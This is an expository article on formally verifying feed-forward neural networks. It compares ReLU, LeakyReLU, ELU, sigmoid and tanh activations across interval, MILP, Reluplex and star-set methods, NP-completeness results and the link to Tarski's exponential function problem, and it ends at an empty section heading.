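# Activation functions and the symbolic verification of neural networks: ReLU, LeakyReLU, ELU, sigmoid and tanh compared

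## What does verifying a network mean, and how do the five activation functions differ?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. In a feed-forward network, the computation passes through a fixed sequence of layers and never loops back. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. Given an input vector x, the layer computes the weighted sums z = Ax + b, one for each neuron, applies f, usually to each sum separately, and passes the result f(z) to the next layer. A neuron's weighted sum before f is applied is called its pre-activation.

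Training adjusts the weights and biases, while the designer usually picks f beforehand. f has to be nonlinear because a stack of weighted sums reduces to a single weighted sum, so without f the network would amount to linear regression, as Jagtap and Karniadakis (2022) note in their survey *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* In a small example from Bollig, three neurons with f(z) = max(0, z) compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2). Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives the larger of x1 and x2, which no weighted sum of the two inputs can produce.

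Verifying a network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The property needs a mathematical definition, which rules out "the network recognises cats", because nobody knows how to define a picture of a cat mathematically. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) points out that people can still define many properties they want a classifier to have, and that robustness is the most studied.

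### The robustness query

Robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. Given a reference input c and a distance ε, the inputs x with |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i form a box around c. The robustness query is whether any input in that box gets a different label from c. Albarghouthi's standard case is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, where each value may change by up to 0.1.

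In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the condition in terms of scores. The desired label must score higher than every other label everywhere in the box. With ten digits, that makes nine comparisons. Each can be expressed as the difference between two scores, which is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Verifying robustness therefore means showing that all these differences stay above zero throughout the box. An input in the box for which any difference is not above zero is a counterexample, known in machine learning as an adversarial example.

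This definition covers only one reference input. Bollig also gives a stronger property that covers a whole set of reference inputs, but its formula must contain the network twice, once for each of the two inputs it compares. A robust network can still be wrong, because if it mislabels c, a successful proof shows that it gives every other input in the box the same wrong label.

### Testing, sound proof and complete proof

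Running the network on many inputs from the box can find a counterexample, but it cannot prove that none exists. The box around a 784-pixel image has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, and the corners are only a tiny part of it. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) starts from this limitation of testing methods for finding adversarial examples.

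A verifier, by contrast, analyzes all inputs in the box together. In Liu and colleagues' definition, it returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete, in their definition, if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when a violation exists. They list termination separately. A verifier with all three qualities always ends with a correct "holds" or "violated", and "complete" below means having all three.

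Most incomplete verifiers are incomplete because they over-approximate. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, and possibly some that it cannot. If every output in this set satisfies the property, the property is proved. If some outputs violate it, the network may never produce them, so the result is "unknown".

Three entrants in the field's annual contest illustrate the differences. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

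- SobolBox samples the box, improves the most promising samples by numerical optimisation, and reports the property as proved when the range of outputs it has found leaves no room for a violation. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range may be wider.
- SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds that certainly enclose the output. If the bounds do not suffice, it returns "unknown". It is sound and incomplete.
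- nnenum is complete for networks with ReLU, the function max(0, z) from the example above.

The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagreed, the tool that claimed a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Completeness did not guarantee a high rank. SuperSimple came ninth of thirteen tools and nnenum eleventh, though the comparison is rough because nnenum entered only twelve benchmarks and SuperSimple entered them all.

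These definitions treat the network as a function on real numbers, but software that runs the network rounds its calculations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) examine this difference in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

### What "symbolic" means

Interval arithmetic, the sound method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. These bounds can be too wide because they don't record that neurons share the same input. Wang and colleagues show this with a very small network. An input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons that compute 2x and −x, and the output is their sum. The neurons have the intervals [0, 2] and [−1, 0], so interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the output. The output actually equals x, so its true range is [0, 1]. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first neuron and x =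 1 in the second.

A symbolic method keeps the formulas 2x and −x, adds them to get x, and puts in the numbers only at the end.

This loss of precision can make a proof fail. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, a network computes a steering angle from an intruding aircraft's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output stays below 20. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which is sound but too wide to prove the property. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, whose range is [6, 16], so the property holds. In experiments with their verifier, ReluVal, symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation of output ranges by about 86% compared with plain intervals.

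Both formulas in the steering example pass through ReLU unchanged because they are positive for every allowed input. If either could also be negative, no single linear formula would describe the neuron's output, and ReluVal would bound that output with two numbers instead. How far a formula can be carried through the network therefore depends on the activation function.

A second symbolic approach is to write the network as a set of constraints instead of computing ranges. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and output y, Bollig's formula amounts to (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z). One such constraint for each neuron, together with the box and the negation of the property, gives a problem for a logic solver. If no values satisfy all the constraints, no counterexample exists. Albarghouthi applies "sound" and "complete" to the translation as well. A translation is sound if it includes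 everything the network can do, and complete if it adds nothing the network cannot do.

Here, "symbolic" covers both formulas in the inputs and constraints between the neurons' values. A sigmoid neuron also has a constraint, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but it contains an exponential. Functions made of finitely many linear pieces permit exact analysis. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) addresses the unsettled question of whether an exact procedure exists for networks with exponentials.

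### The five functions

People chose these functions to help with training, apparently without considering ease of proof. According to Jagtap and Karniadakis, sigmoid was among the most popular activation functions in the early 1990s, and tanh came into wide use later that decade. Both flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, so the corrections that training sends back through the layers shrink towards zero. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. ReLU avoids it for positive inputs, and by 2017 was the most popular choice. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs. *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015) introduced ELU, which takes negative values to bring average outputs nearer zero but levels off for very negative inputs.

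The definitions are:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit): f(z) = z if z > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- LeakyReLU: f(z) = z if z > 0, and 0.1z otherwise.
- ELU (exponential linear unit): f(z) = z if z > 0, and e^z − 1 otherwise.
- Sigmoid: f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- Tanh (hyperbolic tangent): f(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)).

At z = 3, ReLU, LeakyReLU and ELU all return 3, while sigmoid returns about 0.95 and tanh about 0.995. At z = −3, ReLU returns 0, LeakyReLU −0.3, ELU about −0.95, sigmoid about 0.05 and tanh about −0.995.

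LeakyReLU's slope of 0.1 and ELU's scale of 1 (the factor in front of its exponential branch) are the values Clevert and colleagues plot, but both are adjustable. For z below zero, the general LeakyReLU is αz with α between 0 and 1, and the general ELU is α(e^z − 1) with any positive α. Papers commonly use α for both, as the appendix of *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) does, so "α = 0.1" in a description of a network is ambiguous unless the function is named.

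In the table, "one-to-one" means that different inputs always give different outputs, and "onto the reals" means that every real number occurs as an output. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For these functions, it equals the steepest slope.

| | ReLU | LeakyReLU (slope 0.1) | ELU (scale 1) | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
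| Range | 0 and above | all reals | above −1 | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 1 |
| Bounded | below only | no | below only | yes | yes |
| Differentiable | except at 0 | except at 0 | everywhere | everywhere | everywhere |
| One-to-one | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Onto the reals | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear pieces | 2 | 2 | 1, plus an exponential branch | none | none |
| Shape | convex | convex | convex | S-shaped | S-shaped |
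| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

ELU is the function most likely to be misclassified, because it tests z against zero, as ReLU and LeakyReLU do, and has a similar name and graph. One of its two branches is exponential, so it is not piecewise linear, and a method that needs linear branches cannot handle it exactly. Unlike sigmoid and tanh, ELU is unbounded, since it levels off towards −1 on the left but grows without limit on the right.

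ELU's smoothness depends on its scale α. The slope is α just to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the two branches meet without a corner only if α = 1. *Parametric Exponential Linear Unit for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives this as the reason for the usual choice of 1. The scale also affects other entries in the table. At α = 2, the slope rises to 2 as z approaches zero from below and then drops to 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the function is not convex. *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units* (2017) proposes a variant that replaces e^z with e^(z/α) and so has slope 1 at zero for every scale. Even at α = 1, ELU's slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero.

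Of the five functions, only LeakyReLU can be inverted for every real output value, because it alone is both one-to-one and onto the reals. ELU, sigmoid and tanh are one-to-one but not onto. For example, no input gives tanh the value 1.5 or ELU the value −2. ReLU is neither, since it sends every negative input to 0 and never returns a negative number.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look in the table. Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. Changing the weights and biases can therefore turn a tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function, and the constants 1/4 and 1 differ only by this rescaling. Similarly, LeakyReLU is a combination of two ReLUs, max(0, z) − 0.1·max(0, −z). Liu and colleagues mention that several ReLUs can encode other piecewise linear functions too.

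All five functions are non-decreasing, meaning a larger pre-activation never gives a smaller output. Liu and colleagues assume this of every activation function in their survey. The published experiments cover the five unevenly. In Ladner and colleagues' table of their benchmark networks, most rows list ReLU, four list sigmoid, one lists LeakyReLU, and none list tanh or ELU.

### A small network for comparison

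A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand with each function in turn. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The pre-activations are

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

the output is

y = f(z1) + f(z2),

and the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5 for every input in the box.

This is a small robustness query if the network assigns one label when y is at most 2.5 and another when y is larger, and the reference input is (0, 0) with ε = 1. At the reference input, y is 1 for sigmoid and 0 for the other four functions, so the first label applies for all five. The property is that no input in the box changes that label. Both neurons take both inputs, as in the steering example, so a method that ignores the connection between z1 and z2 may lose some precision.

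## Why can ReLU and LeakyReLU networks be analysed exactly?

A ReLU or LeakyReLU neuron applies one of two linear functions, depending on the sign of its pre-activation. Fixing a branch for every neuron makes the network a single linear function on the inputs that follow those branches. A network has finitely many neurons, so there are finitely many combinations of branches, and a verifier can settle a query by checking each one.

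A ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and output y satisfies (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z). For LeakyReLU, y = 0.1z replaces y = 0. Both branches give 0 at z = 0, so both can include that point. The weighted sums, the box and the negated property are also linear. The query therefore belongs to linear real arithmetic, the language of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers joined by "and", "or" and "not". If the weights are rational numbers, as stored weights always are, an algorithm can decide whether any statement in this language is true. Bollig shows this with automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits. Practical verifiers mostly use linear programming instead, which finds the largest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities.

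### The example network in four cases

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 change sign along the two diagonals of the box. The diagonals cut the box into four triangles. The output is linear on each triangle, so it takes its largest and smallest values there at the triangle's corners.

| Signs | Corners of the triangle | ReLU output | LeakyReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x1, from 0 to 2 | 2x1, from 0 to 2 |
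| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2, from 0 to 2 | 1.1x1 + 0.9x2, from −0.2 to 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2, from 0 to 2 | 1.1x1 − 0.9x2, from −0.2 to 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.2x1, from −0.2 to 0 |

The largest ReLU output is 2, so y never exceeds 2.5 and the property holds. It also holds with LeakyReLU, where the output ranges from −0.2 to 2. Both ranges are exact because the network produces the values at their ends.

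ELU also switches branches at z = 0, so it divides the box into the same four triangles. On the triangle with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, however, its output is x1 + x2 + e^(x1 − x2) − 1, which linear programming can't maximise because of the exponential term. Switching at zero makes the number of cases finite, but each case is easy for ReLU and LeakyReLU only because their branches are linear.

### One binary variable for each unstable neuron

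A network with hundreds of neurons has too many cases to list one by one. A single mixed-integer linear program can encode them all more compactly, as a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this encoding as the successor to earlier combinations of logic formulas and linear programs, which produced too many branches on larger networks.

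The version in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation, which interval arithmetic can supply. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU output is always z. If u ≤ 0, it is always 0. Neither case requires a choice. Only if l is negative and u positive is the neuron unstable, and it then receives a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

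y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the two ReLU branches.

LeakyReLU needs no new idea, because with slope α it equals αz + (1 − α)·ReLU(z). Substituting this into the four constraints gives, for α = 0.1,

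y ≥ 0.1z, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.1z + 0.9u·a, y ≤ z − 0.9l(1 − a).

LeakyReLU requires the same number of binary variables and inequalities as ReLU. In the example network, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so either function requires two binary variables. Their four combinations are the four rows of the table.

This is called a "big-M" encoding because any sufficiently large constant could replace u and −l, though tight bounds help the solver. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) also recommends tight bounds when it uses the encoding for another purpose, placing trained ReLU networks inside optimisation problems.

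A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then fixes the binary variables as needed. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out that this linear program is often a poor approximation, so the solver may converge slowly. The approximation is weak for neurons with several inputs because the constraints include the bounds on those inputs only through the totals l and u. At the corner (1, −1) of the example box, z1 is 0 and the first neuron must output 0, but with a = 1/2 the constraints allow it to output 1. For the whole network, fractional values allow y = 3, above the limit of 2.5, so the solver can't prove the property, even though it is true, until it has fixed some of the binary variables.

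### How Reluplex and Marabou postpone the choice

A verifier can also put off choosing between the two cases of each ReLU constraint until it has to. Katz and colleagues built *Reluplex* (2017) on this idea. They describe it as a solver for "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT), which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula in a given mathematical theory, here linear real arithmetic with ReLU constraints added.

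Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that moves from one candidate assignment to another until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex treats a neuron's pre-activation and output as separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them during the search (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It splits a neuron into its two branches only when necessary to guarantee that the search ends, so many neurons are never split.

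The example network is small enough to follow such a search by hand. A counterexample needs y1 + y2 > 2.5, where y1 and y2 are the two neurons' outputs. Suppose the search starts with x1 = x2 = 0, y1 = 2 and y2 = 0.6. All the linear constraints hold, but both ReLU constraints fail because z1 and z2 are 0. Raising z1 to 2 repairs the first neuron but forces x1 = x2 = 1, which leaves z2 at 0 and y2 at 0.6. Lowering y2 to 0 would reduce the sum to 2. Raising z2 to 0.6 while keeping z1 = 2 would require x1 = 1.3, which is outside the box. Every repair violates another constraint because no counterexample exists. The search must then split into cases, and in each case the simplex algorithm finds that the linear constraints contradict one another.

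If a counterexample exists, the repairs may reach it without any split. They may also show early that none exists if the linear constraints conflict whichever branches are taken.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, so one network has 2^300 branch combinations, about 2 × 10^90. The researchers reported that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

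*Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, so it started with the same policy of repairing first and splitting later. Splits can be delayed for LeakyReLU too. The only change is that the repair sets y to 0.1z instead of 0 when z is negative.

### Computing the exact set of outputs

Reluplex searches for one bad input, whereas star sets make it possible to compute every output the network can produce. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends an existing star-set method for ReLU to other activation functions.

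A star set has a centre c, a list of direction vectors v1, …, vm, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α1, …, αm. It contains every point c + α1v1 + … + αmvm whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. The box in the example is the star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −1 and 1. The exact method takes a star through a layer as follows:

1. For the weighted sums, multiply the centre and the directions by the weight matrix and add the bias to the centre. The inequalities stay the same.
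2. For each neuron j in turn, intersect the star with the half-space z_j < 0 and with the half-space z_j ≥ 0. Each intersection only adds one inequality on the coefficients. If a linear program finds that one of the two parts is empty, discard it.
3. Apply the linear function of the branch to each part. On the positive part nothing changes. On the negative part, ReLU sets coordinate j to zero, while LeakyReLU multiplies it by its slope.
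4. Keep the union of the parts and continue with each of them separately.

Every step is exact. The coefficients of the starting star are the inputs, and every step keeps them, so if a final star overlaps the forbidden outputs, the inequalities describe exactly which inputs produce forbidden outputs.

In the example network, the weighted sums turn the box into a diamond in the (z1, z2) plane, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two splits cut the diamond into four triangles, and the analyses of ReLU and LeakyReLU differ from this step on.

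ReLU doesn't change the triangle where both coordinates are positive, which has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It flattens each of the two triangles with one negative coordinate into a line segment, and the triangle with two negative coordinates into a point. Both segments and the point lie on the edge of the unchanged triangle, so three of the four stars add nothing to the set of outputs.

LeakyReLU keeps all four as triangles. It divides negative coordinates by 10, so the triangles' areas become 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.02. They overlap only at their edges, and their union is a lopsided diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2). The sum of the coordinates again ranges from −0.2 to 2.

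Flattening might make deeper ReLU networks somewhat easier to analyse. A flattened star no longer varies in one coordinate, so the next layer's inputs vary less and its neurons may need fewer splits. LeakyReLU never removes this variation completely, though a small slope makes it small. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, since none of the benchmark networks in the 2025 paper uses LeakyReLU.

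### Other piecewise-linear functions, and the run times

The same steps work for any function made of finitely many linear pieces. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, first set out the details for leaky ReLU and three more functions:

- Hard tanh returns z between two limits, usually −1 and 1, and the nearer limit outside them. It splits a star into three.
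- Hard sigmoid rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is constant on either side. It also gives three stars.
- The unit step jumps from one constant to another, so it flattens both of its stars.

The 2025 paper adds a general procedure for functions with k linear pieces. It splits a star into at most k parts and applies each piece's linear function to the corresponding part. The function need not be continuous, as the unit step shows.

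Exact analysis works for hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which are bounded and roughly S-shaped like tanh and sigmoid but made of straight segments. The method can't handle tanh and sigmoid because they curve between their flat ends, not because they are bounded or S-shaped. A proof about a hard tanh network applies to the tanh network it imitates only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

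Antal and colleagues compared the exact method with a faster one that replaces the stars at each unstable neuron with a single larger star enclosing them. They allowed 48 hours per run. On ACAS Xu and the drone networks, the exact method used eight threads and the faster method used one, so the difference in computation there was greater than the difference in running time.

| Benchmark | Activation functions | Exact method | Single enclosing star |
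|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 1 | ReLU | 35,245 s on average | 2,293 s on average |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | ReLU | 279 s on average | 12 s on average |
| Drone hovering, 16 robustness queries | ReLU | 9 proved, 3 violated, 4 timeouts | none proved, at most 86 s each |
| Sonar classifier, 4 robustness queries with ε = 0.01 | ReLU, hard sigmoid, unit step | 2 proved, 2 violated, 4 to 206 s each | 1 proved, 3 undecided, under 0.5 s each |
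| Thermostat, 1 safety property | ReLU, unit step | violated, 0.03 s | undecided, 0.02 s |

The sonar results are the closest to the robustness query defined here. The classifier uses 60 measurements to distinguish rocks from metal cylinders. At ε = 0.01, the exact method proved one of the four inputs robust in 34 seconds, while the faster method gave no answer for that input. At ε = 0.001, both methods proved all four inputs robust, and the exact method took less than 4 seconds per input. A smaller box makes fewer neurons unstable, so the exact method has fewer stars to process and the faster method has less to over-approximate.

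For the thermostat, the exact method also produced the set of inputs that violate the property. Antal and colleagues ran the network on one of these inputs, and the heater switched on when it should have switched off.

They also ran the general procedure on the ACAS Xu networks, treating each ReLU as an arbitrary piecewise-linear function. In all 90 runs it gave the same answers and the same number of stars as the ReLU version. Run times were mostly similar, though the ReLU version was clearly faster in some cases.

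These experiments give little evidence about the speed of the other functions. The networks use ReLU in every hidden layer, with hard sigmoid and unit step only at the output, and don't use hard tanh. The group didn't compare against NNV, the existing star-set tool, because it runs in MATLAB and they had no licence.

### What exactness costs

With n unstable neurons, an exact method may face 2^n cases. The actual number is often far smaller, because many combinations of signs can't occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron changes sign along a line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Ten neurons then give at most 56 cases instead of 1,024. For property 4 of ACAS Xu, the runs that Antal and colleagues list in detail ended with between 542 and 13,143 stars, far fewer than 2^300.

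Still, no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in a region defined by linear inequalities leads to an output in another such region is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

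Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is in NP because the list of branches its neurons take can serve as evidence. The list contains one bit per neuron, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether some input leads to those branches and violates the property. The same argument works for LeakyReLU. Using the counterexample itself as evidence is less safe, because a real number may have infinitely many digits, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) notes that guessing one makes no sense without a bound on its length.

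The proof of hardness turns a known NP-complete problem, satisfiability, into a question about a network. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2", which must all hold. Manino and colleagues build the network as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause becomes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms. This is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all are false.
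- All clauses hold exactly when these ReLU outputs add up to 0.

The inputs, however, can take any value from 0 to 1, and fractional values can give a wrong result. For example, the four clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2" can't all be true, but at x1 = x2 = 0.5 the terms of each clause add up to 1, so the network counts all four as satisfied. The construction therefore needs an extra condition that forces each input to be 0 or 1.

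The classic proof used the condition ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) ≤ δ for a small positive δ, which was supposed to keep x within δ of 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues noticed that it excludes nothing. The left side is δ at x = 0 and at x = 1, and it is smaller everywhere in between, so every x in the interval passes. Their replacement is

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

If x is at most 1/2, the ReLU term is 0 and the equation reduces to x = 0. If x is larger, the equation becomes 1 − x = 0, so x = 1.

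Their network has separate outputs for the clauses and for this condition, but one score is enough. The score is 1 minus the sum of the ReLU outputs of all clauses and the terms x − ReLU(2x − 1) for all inputs. None of the subtracted terms is negative, so the score reaches 1 only if all of them are 0, which means that the inputs are a true solution of the formula. A network built on this score can change its label when the score reaches 1. At the reference input, every coordinate is 0.5 and the score is below 1. Asking whether any input in the box with ε = 0.5 changes the label is then an ordinary robustness query, and it has the same answer as the satisfiability problem.

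The flaw in the old condition was therefore a gap in a proof, and the theorem still holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, also repaired errors in both halves of the original argument and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved NP-completeness even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, where the difficulty comes from depth.

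LeakyReLU networks are no easier to verify exactly in the worst case, because two LeakyReLU neurons can together compute one ReLU. If f is LeakyReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs, then ReLU(z) = (f(z) + 0.1·f(−z))/0.99. The sum in brackets is z − 0.01z = 0.99z for positive z and 0.1z − 0.1z = 0 for negative z. Replacing every ReLU in the satisfiability network with such a pair at most doubles the number of hidden neurons, so exact verification is NP-complete for LeakyReLU as well.

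## Can sigmoid, tanh and ELU networks be decided exactly?

Nobody knows whether any algorithm always ends with the correct answer for sigmoid, tanh and ELU networks. Their formulas contain an exponential, which leads to an open problem in logic. But if a verifier may give either answer in close cases, an algorithm exists, and the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU.

### How a neuron becomes an exponential constraint

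Clearing the fraction in sigmoid's definition, with h for the neuron's output and exp(z) for e^z, gives

(exp(z) + 1) · h = exp(z).

Tanh is similarly encoded as (exp(z) + exp(−z)) · h = exp(z) − exp(−z). ELU still needs two cases, split at zero: (z > 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = exp(z) − 1). The rest of the query is the same as for ReLU.

The logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". Tarski's exponential function problem is whether this remains true when the statements can also contain exp. It has been open since the 1950s.

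With sigmoid, the example network's output is always below the limit of 2.5, because it is the sum of two values below 1. A limit of 1.47 is a closer test. The output is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both pre-activations are 1 and y = 2e/(e + 1), about 1.4621, so the network stays below 1.47.

A computer can calculate such a maximum to any number of digits by cutting the box into small enough cells. This settles whether the maximum exceeds the limit, unless the two are exactly equal. Here the maximum can't equal any rational limit, because e is irrational. In a deeper network, there may be no proof that the two differ, and if they are equal, the calculation never ends.

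Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, prove a related result about statements that assert only that certain numbers exist. An algorithm can confirm every true statement of this kind that uses strict inequalities and no equations, even if it includes exponentials. The question of whether allowing equations makes the problem harder is again equivalent to Tarski's problem.

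Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that with some activation functions it may be impossible to tell whether two scores are tied or which is larger, even at a single input. A verifier might then be unable to determine the label of the reference input.

Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, would rule out unexpected ties. Suppose rational multiples of the numbers z1, …, zn can sum to zero only when every multiple is zero. The conjecture is that some n of the 2n numbers z1, …, zn, e^z1, …, e^zn are then not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. For example, if z1 = 1 and z2 = e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and e^e. Since 1 satisfies a polynomial equation by itself, the conjecture implies that no such equation links e and e^e. In particular, e^e would be irrational, which nobody has proved. Exponentials inside exponentials,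 like e^e, also occur in networks with two hidden layers.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Verisig* that sigmoid networks of any depth are decidable under the same condition, and note similar results for tanh. The same follows for ELU, since its constraint uses only arithmetic, comparisons and exp.

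### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

An algorithm for exponential arithmetic would verify these networks, but networks might be a simpler special case. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, by Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz, shows that they are not, provided that they may use one additional activation function. This function, NLReLU, is a logarithmic variant of ReLU:

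NLReLU(z) = ln(max(0, z) + 1).

The theorem is that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable exactly when exponential arithmetic is.

The translation above gives one direction. It replaces each sigmoid or tanh neuron with the corresponding constraints, and each NLReLU neuron with output h with the equation exp(h) = max(0, z) + 1. An algorithm for exponential arithmetic can then decide the statement.

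The other direction turns a statement of exponential arithmetic into a question about networks. Networks multiply values by fixed weights but not by each other, so the proof has to construct multiplication as well as the exponential, and it uses the logarithm for both.

For x between 0 and 1, three constraints are enough to define ln(x):

- x = sigmoid(a) gives a = ln(x) − ln(1 − x).
- x = tanh(b) gives 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).
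- c = NLReLU(x) gives c = ln(1 + x).

The expression a − 2b + c simplifies to ln(x). At x = 1/2, for example, it is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) alone equals ln(x).

Multiplication of positive numbers follows from ln(pq) = ln(p) + ln(q), and separate cases handle zero and negative numbers. The exponential is harder to handle because statements in exponential arithmetic may contain both "there exists" and "for all", whereas verification queries contain only "there exists". Every such statement has an equivalent without "for all", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to compute it.

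They therefore use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of exp. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that the conversion is computable for it, and that an algorithm for arithmetic with this function would also settle Tarski's problem. The constraint ln(y) · (x² + 1) = 1 defines the function using only the logarithm and multiplication.

The second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. Isac and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to remove the requirement in future work. As it stands, their theorem doesn't prove the equivalence for networks whose only activation functions are sigmoid, tanh or both. The proof could use just sigmoid and NLReLU, because tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so the second constraint can be written as (1 + x)/2 = sigmoid(2b).

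Sigmoid lacks the multiplication of unknowns that training provides. Hankala and colleagues proved, without using NLReLU, that deciding whether some choice of weights brings a sigmoid network's training error below a given value is equivalent to Tarski's problem. In training, the weights are unknowns, so the constraints already contain products of unknowns. With multiplication, the equation (1 − h) · exp(z) = h defines the exponential directly from a sigmoid neuron with input z and output h. In verification, the weights are fixed, so products of unknowns can come only from the activation functions.

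The theorem is also about verification queries in general, whose inputs may be any real numbers. A robustness query restricts its inputs to a box, so the second direction doesn't directly apply to it.

### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

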